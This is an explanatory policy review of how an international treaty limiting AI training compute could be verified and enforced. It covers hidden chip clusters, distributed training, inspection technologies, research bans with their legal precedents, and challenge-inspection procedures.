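### What a hidden cluster could do

Suppose someone keeps 10,000 H100s hidden. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each, together the chips perform 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about 6.3 years.

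| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 63 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 7.6 months |

With 8-bit numbers, all these times are half as long.

With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would usually find a hidden data centre too late. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in 2.3 days, before anyone could spot it, argue about it and send inspectors. A container with a hundred chips, which satellites cannot pick out, would break the limit in under eight months. Enforcement would have to depend almost entirely on the registry, which could miss very few chips. If it missed only 0.1% of 20.2 million chips, those chips could form more than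 80 clusters of 230 H100s, each able to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP gives inspectors years instead of days to find a secret training run. A six-year secret run on 10,000 chips would also be hard to sustain, because hardware would fail and there would be no legal source of spare parts. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, it recorded about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have a failure every five hours and about 11,000 over the whole run.

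A cheat would also have little reason to keep a run going for so long, because a later run with better methods would overtake it. Rahman uses an Epoch AI formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. Rahman assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% under a strict treaty. The logarithms add up to 0.49, so T is about two years. In that time 10,000 H100s would perform 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is about a third of 10²⁷ but more than 300 times MIRI's limit.

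A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the higher limit in under eight months, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of up to that size. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit by making smaller clusters more capable. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after three years the 10,000 hidden chips could take about three months to train a model that matches one needing 10²⁷ FLOP today.

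### Training across many small sites

Instead of keeping hidden chips in one building, a developer could spread them over many sites, each small enough that it would not have to be declared. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish this from projects in which volunteers pool their own computers, but warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down.

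In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections after each step, over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. Newer methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, need much less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then send each other a compressed record of how their copies have changed, average the changes and resume training. A connection of 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American household's download speed, can be enough. This method wastes some computation, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is worse than the model a single cluster would have produced.

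People have trained models this way, though not yet at the scale of the largest models. The biggest published run Rahman found is Covenant-72B, from 2026, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit, and matched Meta's older Llama-2-70B. For larger runs, Rahman relies on a simulator, assuming sites of at most sixteen H100-equivalents, ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training.

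| Training compute | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | FLOP needed for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is unsurprising, because by Scher and colleagues' figures a single sixteen-chip cluster could already reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The second is more worrying, because someone could train a model at several times the forbidden level for the price of a few dozen expensive houses. Going from the second row to the third costs over 120 times as much and yields the equivalent of only about three times as much training. Spreading out the chips is therefore a cheap way to break a low limit, but very poor value for breaking a high one. The last row is the least certain, because the experiments behind the simulator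 involved no more than sixteen copies of a model.

MIRI acknowledged the problem in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, an April 2026 post that previewed Rahman's results. The draft agreement already prohibited linking small clusters for a joint training run, but an inspector who found one of them might be unable to prove that it was part of anything larger. Some chips also have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site within the sixteen-chip limit could hold a much bigger model than the drafters had intended. MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of sixteen H100s, to its definition of a cluster.

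The amendment makes cheating more expensive but doesn't prevent it. According to the post, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, a month later, keeps the fivefold increase in sites but estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more. The amendment doesn't affect the cheapest violation in his table, which uses two sites with sixteen H100s each, exactly the new limit.

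MIRI's other answer is that a secret this large would come out. The post considers a network of tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and says it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report it. That is convincing for a network of that size, but less so for 34 sites, or about 170 under the memory limit, which a small and loyal staff might be able to run.

Rahman also rejected controls on the internet itself. Monitoring traffic would reveal very little, and slowing everyone's connection enough to matter would place what he calls an extreme burden on the public. He prefers a chip registry with location checks, which he rates as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. A registry works especially well against a scattered network, which needs more chips than a single data centre to produce the same model and so has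 more to hide. Short-notice inspections would also help, since finding one site could lead inspectors to the rest.

Location checks would do the most good if manufacturers introduced them before a treaty. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, then in two years about 84% of the world's AI compute will come from chips sold between now and then.

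## Checking what declared chips are used for

An operator can register a data centre and still break the agreement. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours, then use the chips to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are being used for. The operator will not want to let them look, because the same machines hold its models, methods and customers' conversations.

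Training and inference run on the same chips and use largely the same arithmetic. But unlike inference, training repeatedly changes the model's weights and requires the chips to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Most ways of checking what chips are used for rely on detecting one of these differences.

### Watching from outside the machines

Resident inspectors can count chips, install cameras, watch who enters the data center, and check that nobody has moved a cable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspectors can tell little about what job a rack is running by looking at it.

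People who work at a data centre usually know what its chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence). Whistleblower programmes and interviews are less likely to work when a cheat needs few accomplices or when the accomplices are loyal. A secret training run inside an ordinary data centre may need only a handful, since the building, power and chips are already there.

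Power readings reveal little about the user beyond when the chips are busy and how hard they are working. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that such readings could reliably expose a state that was trying to disguise its training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since reported better results. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current while the GPU idled, ran inference and trained. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work, without any examples of training, and flagged whatever didn't fit. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the program caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

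The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for chips that trigger the alarm repeatedly. A more serious problem is that a dishonest operator could secretly train during the initial recording. The program would then learn to treat training as normal and could miss it later without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would have to know what the chip was doing during that recording, perhaps through the temporary access to code that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

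Limiting the links between chips makes forbidden training difficult, so inspectors do not have to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text but is too slow for the corrections to the model that training produces. Setting up these limits would require physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to anyone's code.

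Suppose the slow link carries 10 megabytes a second. Sending one set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take 10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A low-bandwidth training method that cut the traffic a hundredfold would reduce this to about 17 minutes, which is slow but perhaps workable.

Link limits also work much better with a high compute cap. A group of 128 H100s that sent nothing outside the group would need about 500 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only six months to reach 10²⁴ and 18 days to reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³.

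### One declared job from start to finish

Inspectors need evidence from the computers' traffic to establish which program ran. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how to collect that evidence without giving it to the inspectors. An operator might declare, for example, that a rack is running an approved chat model, which answered a customer's tax question at 14:00.

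Before the rack goes into service, the operator gives the inspectors a hash of the model's weights and code. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, and changing a single weight produces a different hash.

A network tap copies the traffic on the rack's cables. A simple processor, which nobody can reprogram, hashes each slice of traffic, signs the hash and sends it to the inspectors. The operator keeps the questions and answers in its own storage and supplies a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which requests.

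Later the inspectors pick entries from the manifest at random, and one of them is the tax question. The operator must load the stored question, answer and model into an isolated computer inside the data centre. The computer recalculates the hashes, which will differ from the originals if the operator has altered anything. It then runs the approved model on the question again and compares the new answer with the stored one. The inspectors receive only a result in a format both sides agreed beforehand, such as "match" or "no match".

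If the rack had really been exchanging training corrections at 14:00, the operator would have to invent a question and answer with the same hashes as that traffic, which is practically impossible. The inspectors don't have to check many jobs, either. If a fraction f of the entries is false and they check n at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of entries are false, 300 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 0.1% are false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These figures don't depend on the number of chips, so the number of checks can stay small even in a very large data centre.

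A "no match" can occur without cheating. Hardware occasionally makes errors, and a model may answer the same question slightly differently because chips add numbers in a varying order and round them differently. Software can keep the order constant, which the AI company Thinking Machines reports reduces speed by about 5%. Without such software, inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater could hide information in them. The draft also calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, to establish whether a fault or cheating caused a mismatch.

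Taps on a rack's outside cables will miss training that stays within the rack, so inspectors also need compute accounting, which checks that the declared jobs account for nearly all the computation the chips could have done. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers tests that would account for more than 95% of a chip's computation. An unaccounted 5% of a 100,000-chip data centre equals 5,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days but would need more than twelve years to reach 10²⁷.

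### Checking permitted training

Under a treaty that bans all training, inspectors need only confirm that chips are running approved models. MIRI's draft allows monitored training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so its inspectors would also have to confirm that each run stayed within its declared size. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) calls this "training verification" and considers it technically harder, but warns against putting nearly all the effort into checking inference. Plan A would start with inference and add verified training later.

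The main method for checking training goes back to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep the records needed to repeat any part of the run, including its code, data and regular saved copies of the model. An inspector who retrieves a snapshot can ask where in the run it belongs, then repeat the training from the previous saved copy up to that point. If the weights match, the chip was doing the declared work at that moment. The sampling formula applies too, with f as the share of chip time spent on hidden work.

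A developer might still prepare code and data that pass the re-run while hiding something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

Their methods are also meant for activity on thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times what MIRI would allow. Much of the research on verification therefore targets larger violations than MIRI's inspectors would have to catch.

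### Protecting the operator's secrets

The isolated computer that re-runs the work must handle the operator's data in readable form. The inspectors will worry that the operator has rigged it to report a match when there is none, and the operator will worry that the inspectors have rigged it to leak the data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and can run privacy-preserving computations. The data centre could take in a model and its records and return only a yes or no.

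Ordinary data centres would hold narrow-purpose hardware, such as a device that only calculates hashes. It would be easier to examine than a general-purpose computer and have less room for a hidden function. But neither government can yet prove that an advanced chip made by the other is free of sabotage. *A system overview* describes a design in which several processors from separate supply chains calculate the same hash and compare results, so a cheat would have to corrupt all of them.

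The taps in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would expose traffic in readable form to a server that the inspecting side trusts. Inspectors could then see exactly which program ran, which makes their work easier, but the taps could also reveal training methods and private messages. The loss of research secrets is mostly intended, because *Plan A* would make all AI research public. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as letting everyone see roughly anything one AI researcher can see, including training code and designs for new models. Whether inspectors should have access to customers' messages is a separate question, mainly one of civil liberties.

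Engineers can also limit how fast data can leave the isolated computer, though this protects large secrets much better than small ones. At a limit of 1,000 bits a second, leaking a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, but leaking a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds.

Cryptography may eventually make the isolated computer unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports work on proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and suggests that they could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. These proofs can keep the model's weights secret. They have usually required far more computation than running the model, but inspectors would need them only for a random sample of answers. A proof about one answer would not show what else the chips were doing, so inspectors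 would still need compute accounting.

Security features inside the chips could provide the most detailed evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data from the machine's owner while the chip processes it. Some chips already have versions of both for ordinary cybersecurity. Under a treaty, a chip could also keep a signed log of its work for confidential analysis.

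But everyone would then have to trust the chip and its supplier, and Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips might have to be replaced. An alternative is to put a secure processor beside each existing chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Some of these devices could also enforce the limit by stopping chips that lack permission to run.

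### What is ready to use

| Method | What inspectors learn about the user | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and interviews | Site layout, equipment, and whatever staff disclose | Usable now |
| Power sensors | When chips are busy, and roughly what kind of work they are doing | Tested in experiments |
| Limits on links | Very little | Design that needs minor changes to existing equipment |
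| Network taps with sampled re-running | Only an agreed result if the isolated computer is secure, or readable traffic under Plan A | Small prototypes |
| Training snapshots | An agreed result, if the re-run is private | Design |
| Security features in chips | Potentially everything the chip runs, unless the analysis is confidential | Basic versions on sale, treaty versions only designed |
| Cryptographic proofs | Which registered model gave an answer | Research |

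People disagree about how soon this could work. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists how compute is divided between training and inference among the things states could verify immediately or in the near future. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

Part of the difference is that Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that training spread over many sites works almost as well as training in one place, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that inspectors must check even secret military uses. These assumptions are sensible for a treaty between rivals, because a government that hides a training run won't limit itself to methods that a laboratory has tested.

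Engineers have started to build parts of the system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site at Lucid Computing, a start-up, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks on servers with H100s. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

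*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists further questions that engineers still have to answer to go from tapping a rack to tapping a whole data centre: whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it, how to handle data spread across several fibres, and whether factories could make enough taps in time.

These gaps would not prevent a treaty, but they would make one more expensive. In the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A data centre that should be drawing almost no power is much easier to check than one allowed to run only some programs, but shutting it down deprives its customers of lawful AI services. Better tools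 would let the data centres turn back on.

### Audited compute disclosures

AI companies could begin some of the accounting before any treaty exists. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the figures.

Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type and time. For research jobs, the log would also identify the owner, code and data. For inference jobs, it would record the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes), the account used and whether the output later feeds into training. It would also include the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that forbids the company from keeping data.

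People and AI systems would then classify the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would publish the total compute used for each category, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about thirty randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities research. In an invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%.

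These checks are meant to make it possible to limit capabilities research. In the blog post announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by about a year.

They concede that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company could use outside chips that it doesn't report, or classify capabilities research as something else. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error around 6% even under significant adversarial pressure, but the system is only a proposal, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of it.

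If the figure means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. A gap that size might be acceptable if the goal is to slow research, but it could hide a forbidden training run. The scheme also relies partly on executives' fear of liability for false reports. A cheating government could protect them from the courts and might also pressure the auditors.

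### Whether inference can stay outside the limit

In 2025 MIRI's researchers wrote that inference by existing models did not obviously advance superintelligence. If so, inspectors could confirm that a data centre was not training models and ignore what its customers asked. That position was reasonable while people did nearly all AI research, but it is much harder to defend now that AI models do a growing share of it. A permitted model can help find efficiencies that weaken a fixed compute limit even if no one exceeds it.

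Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses the term "software overhang" for the unused software improvements that build up while training is paused. Developers can apply all of them at once when training resumes, so a pause that covers only training may end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Others may also steal the improvements or learn of them. Under a treaty meant to last for decades, the overhang could become very large, and someone with hidden chips could use it before the treaty ended.

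Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. A cheat could do that part openly in a declared data centre, where inspectors would see an approved model answering questions, then take the results to a smaller hidden cluster to update the weights.

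MIRI's view still holds for most customers, since asking a model about tax, for example, does not advance superintelligence. Testing a new training method also requires training runs that the limit can restrict. But researchers can run many experiments on small models, well below the monitored band.

Extending the checks to inference would be much more intrusive. Confirming that an approved model ran need not reveal anything about the conversation, but deciding whether the model was doing AI research means examining its prompts and outputs. To protect privacy, a classifier inside the isolated computer could report only the number of suspicious jobs. But code for training a small medical model can look much like code for training a language model, so someone would have to settle the doubtful cases. They would have no transcript to check if customers had forbidden the provider to keep their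 data.

Inspectors could not exempt customers' use from checks because, as Lifland points out, a company could have AI research done through its own public service, or a competitor's, and bring the results back in. They could limit their checks to the accounts that use the most compute, since large-scale automated research takes far more than ordinary conversation. A company that wanted to cheat might then split the work among thousands of small accounts, and providers would have to check who was behind them.

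## Restricting research on AI methods

A limit on chips does little to stop research that needs few of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that Peter Barnett of MIRI studied the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft would let anyone run twice that many chips unmonitored, and would begin monitoring training only at ten times that much compute. A small team could therefore keep finding such methods without breaking any rule about hardware, and each new method would make a fixed limit slightly less effective.

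Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches outside deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models. Such approaches would probably need far less computation, so a chip limit might barely affect them.

Chip rules would slow some research by themselves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. Under a treaty, researchers would struggle to test such improvements and would gain less from using them, so methods would probably improve more slowly than before. Scher still thinks a lasting halt needs limits on both chips and research.

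### Ban the research or publish it

Plan A would require AI research to be public, which is almost the opposite of MIRI's ban. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends a version in which companies would train models and run experiments in special data centres, where American and Chinese monitors would log everything. Model weights and some of the data would stay hidden. Anyone could ask to see the rest, including code and models' written reasoning, or rent chips in the data centres to run their own experiments.

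To stop people stealing the weights, the data centre would send out only about one megabyte a second, and the public could read a copy of everything sent. At that speed, someone could still send out a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about twelve days, so somebody would also have to examine the traffic.

The plan's designers want openness mainly because it would improve regulation. Today the technical experts with the latest information work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Publication would let outsiders check those experts' advice. It would also weaken the incentive to race, because a company could not keep a better algorithm to itself.

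But secret projects could use the published methods too. The designers guess very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 47% if auditors released only redacted reports and 14% if researchers had to stay inside the data centre. They accept the leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Cotra likes the idea of full transparency but thinks it would be very hard to achieve. Powerful companies would lose most of their intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

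Under Plan A, both governments would also limit how fast algorithms improve, and could ban particular methods. The sharper disagreement with MIRI is over whether researchers may discuss their work. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that AI had advanced because researchers shared their discoveries freely, and wanted penalties for spreading new ones. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to a stricter version if it were politically feasible.

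### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Applied research could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

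A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort the restricted work into "controlled" and "prohibited". States could allow controlled research only if they monitored it and let the division review it. They would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing prohibited research. The division could move the boundaries as the science changed. In the treaty text that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the emergency procedure for changing compute limits covers these boundaries too.

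Article VIII also bars members from assisting or sharing prohibited research, including through funding, teaching and publishing. The drafters wanted to cover projects that cross borders, such as one in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The wording does not make clear whether a lecturer could still teach methods already in textbooks.

### Checking on researchers

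Under Article IX, each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who accidentally discover something prohibited, and would pass their reports to the Research Controls division. This could defeat the purpose of secrecy, because the division includes representatives of every member state, and any of their governments would be tempted to use a highly efficient training method in secret.

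As part of the international checks, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have done restricted research or closely related work, perhaps with someone from the interviewee's own government present to prevent misconduct. The division could also track where these people work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside organisations such as former AI laboratories.

How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors named in papers and announcements for six families of models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The table uses these estimates and assumes that one interviewer can see 200 people a year.

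| Group | Approximate size | Interviewers needed to see everyone once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 25 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 5,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million (could be several times more or less) | 50,000 |

A small office could interview the first group, but interviewing the last would take a large police force, and nearly everyone questioned would have nothing to report.

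Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. For secret projects, the most promising are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The list also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening. For declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI system that reads all the code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would have to confirm that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. More intrusive options include monitoring software on work computers and secure offices where staff may not bring their own phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

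The draft leaves penalties to each state but says they may need to be severe. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes up to twenty years in prison for violating its bans. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary of the bill mentions no limits on publishing or teaching.

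### Nuclear secrets, cryptography and other precedents

Physicists began to keep nuclear research secret before governments required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The graphite result stayed secret because few people knew it and all of them wanted to keep it secret.

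The "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files, until officials release it. Mark and Scher observe that nine states now have nuclear weapons and that nobody has publicly reported one in private hands. They add that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this, since a bomb also takes a huge industrial effort. An AI team that needs only eight chips does not need a comparable industrial effort.

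In 1979 the government tried to enforce the rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The magazine published the article, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Export rules on cryptography, the science of secret codes, had a worse result. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a munition, and Scher and colleagues say this held back its development and use by private companies. The rules did not keep strong encryption inside the country, because the program PGP spread around the world over the internet after its release in 1991. American companies also sold deliberately weakened products abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could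 still force many websites to use the weakened encryption.

American agencies can also place a secrecy order on a patent application, which can forbid the inventor to publish or even use the invention. They have issued hundreds for cryptography alone. The orders are fairly easy to apply because inventors bring their work to the patent office, whereas someone can post a training method online before any official has seen it.

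The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A similar program for AI researchers would cost more per person, but even at $1 million a year each, supporting 5,000 of them would cost $5 billion a year, less than the $7 billion of chips needed to reach Aguirre's limit in 100 days. Researchers could still do forbidden work in their spare time, but the salary would remove one reason to do it.

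Most of these measures kept knowledge from rivals while the government's own scientists continued their research, whereas MIRI wants everyone to stop. A closer precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. They agreed because they shared a concern about the dangers, but many AI researchers do not share MIRI's concern about AI.

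### Would American courts allow it?

A treaty cannot override the US Constitution, so an American research ban would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher conclude that a system for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

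It would be hard to prove in court that publishing a paper about training methods would directly cause harm. Somebody else would have to read the paper, gather chips and train a model before anyone was harmed, and experts would disagree about whether the model was dangerous. A trial could also reveal the methods the government wanted to keep secret. Mark and Scher note that American officials often handle leaks internally for this reason.

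The cryptography disputes suggest how judges might reason. Daniel Bernstein, an academic, argued that the export rules prevented him from teaching or publishing his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that they restrained his speech. According to Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, three appeals courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code, although one later withdrew its opinion. The courts did not protect everything a program does, and the Sixth Circuit said that judges weighing the government's reasons for regulating code should also consider what the code can do.

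Mark and Scher expect academic research to receive the strongest protection, and commercial research possibly less. They think the First Amendment probably does not cover model weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech. The question is unsettled. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* presents a related legal analysis as a starting point, on a subject outside the team's expertise.

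Mark and Scher think courts would more readily accept a licensing system for AI models, with proper procedures for appeal. Limits on experiments would probably also be easier to defend than limits on papers, because they regulate what people do with chips. American courts are therefore more likely to strike down Article VIII's ban on teaching and publishing than its other parts. China's courts would not pose the same obstacle, so China could end up keeping a rule that the United States could not enforce at home.

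### Vague rules, lost science and hidden teams

Researchers would need to know in advance what was illegal, but the draft's key phrases, such as "significantly increase", do not make that clear. For example, a better way to train a medical model might turn out to improve chatbots too. The book's treaty describes its own definition of AI as "possibly too broad" and in need of work to exclude spellcheckers. Scher proposes that researchers register controlled projects before starting them, with software doing most of the screening. This would protect researchers who followed an approved plan and make it much easier to convict those who avoided registration. But Scher admits that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead.

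The ban could also prevent a great deal of useful research. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from an American technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Scher and colleagues reply that applied work would remain legal. They agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and expect the ban to cover a fairly broad range of AI research but do little damage to other fields. Some of that damage is hard to avoid, because people who are unsure what the ban covers will also avoid research that is legal.

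The ban would also work mainly by deterring people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, improvements that now take one year would take ten to a hundred. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas.

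A few secret research projects could be very hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concede that work on a new kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Their main answer is to stop such a team from using what it finds. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would eventually want a big cluster. Inspectors who review the training code used on monitored chips can look for methods that nobody has published or approved. This check does not work if the team also has a large enough hidden cluster.

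AI systems that do research make a research ban harder to enforce. Officials cannot interview a model or track its employment, and it will not report its owner unless someone has built it to. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of the training data for new models so that they would be poor at AI research, but this would not affect models people have already downloaded. Once such models can do AI research without human experts, a secret project needs only chips, and enforcing the ban depends on inspectors finding those chips.

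## Deciding whether a state has broken the agreement

Sensors, records and informants can only give governments grounds for suspicion. Before anyone imposes sanctions or demands that a site close, the members need a way to decide whether a violation has happened, and it has to produce a decision before the forbidden training run ends.

### From accusation to ruling

Scher and colleagues borrowed most of their procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and made it faster. Suppose American analysts think that a warehouse in China holds several thousand undeclared chips. The United States notifies China, the Executive Council and the head of the treaty's technical body. China then has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain the building, compared with ten days for an explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

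If the explanation doesn't satisfy the Americans, they can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, China has to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The inspectors tell the Council only what bears on the agreement, and the Council decides whether China has broken it. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

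If a state starts with the exchange of letters, inspectors could enter on the sixth day at the earliest, and only if the Council approved the inspection request immediately. The draft sets no deadline for that approval or for the final ruling. A state with credible information can skip the letters and request an inspection at once, which might cut the wait to a day or two.

A cheating state could remove a model in the last 24 hours. A trillion one-byte weights fit on a portable drive, and a gigabit internet connection could send them elsewhere in a little over two hours, which inspectors searching cars would not detect. Several thousand chips are much harder to move, so inspectors would have a better chance of proving that undeclared chips exist than of proving what they had been used for.

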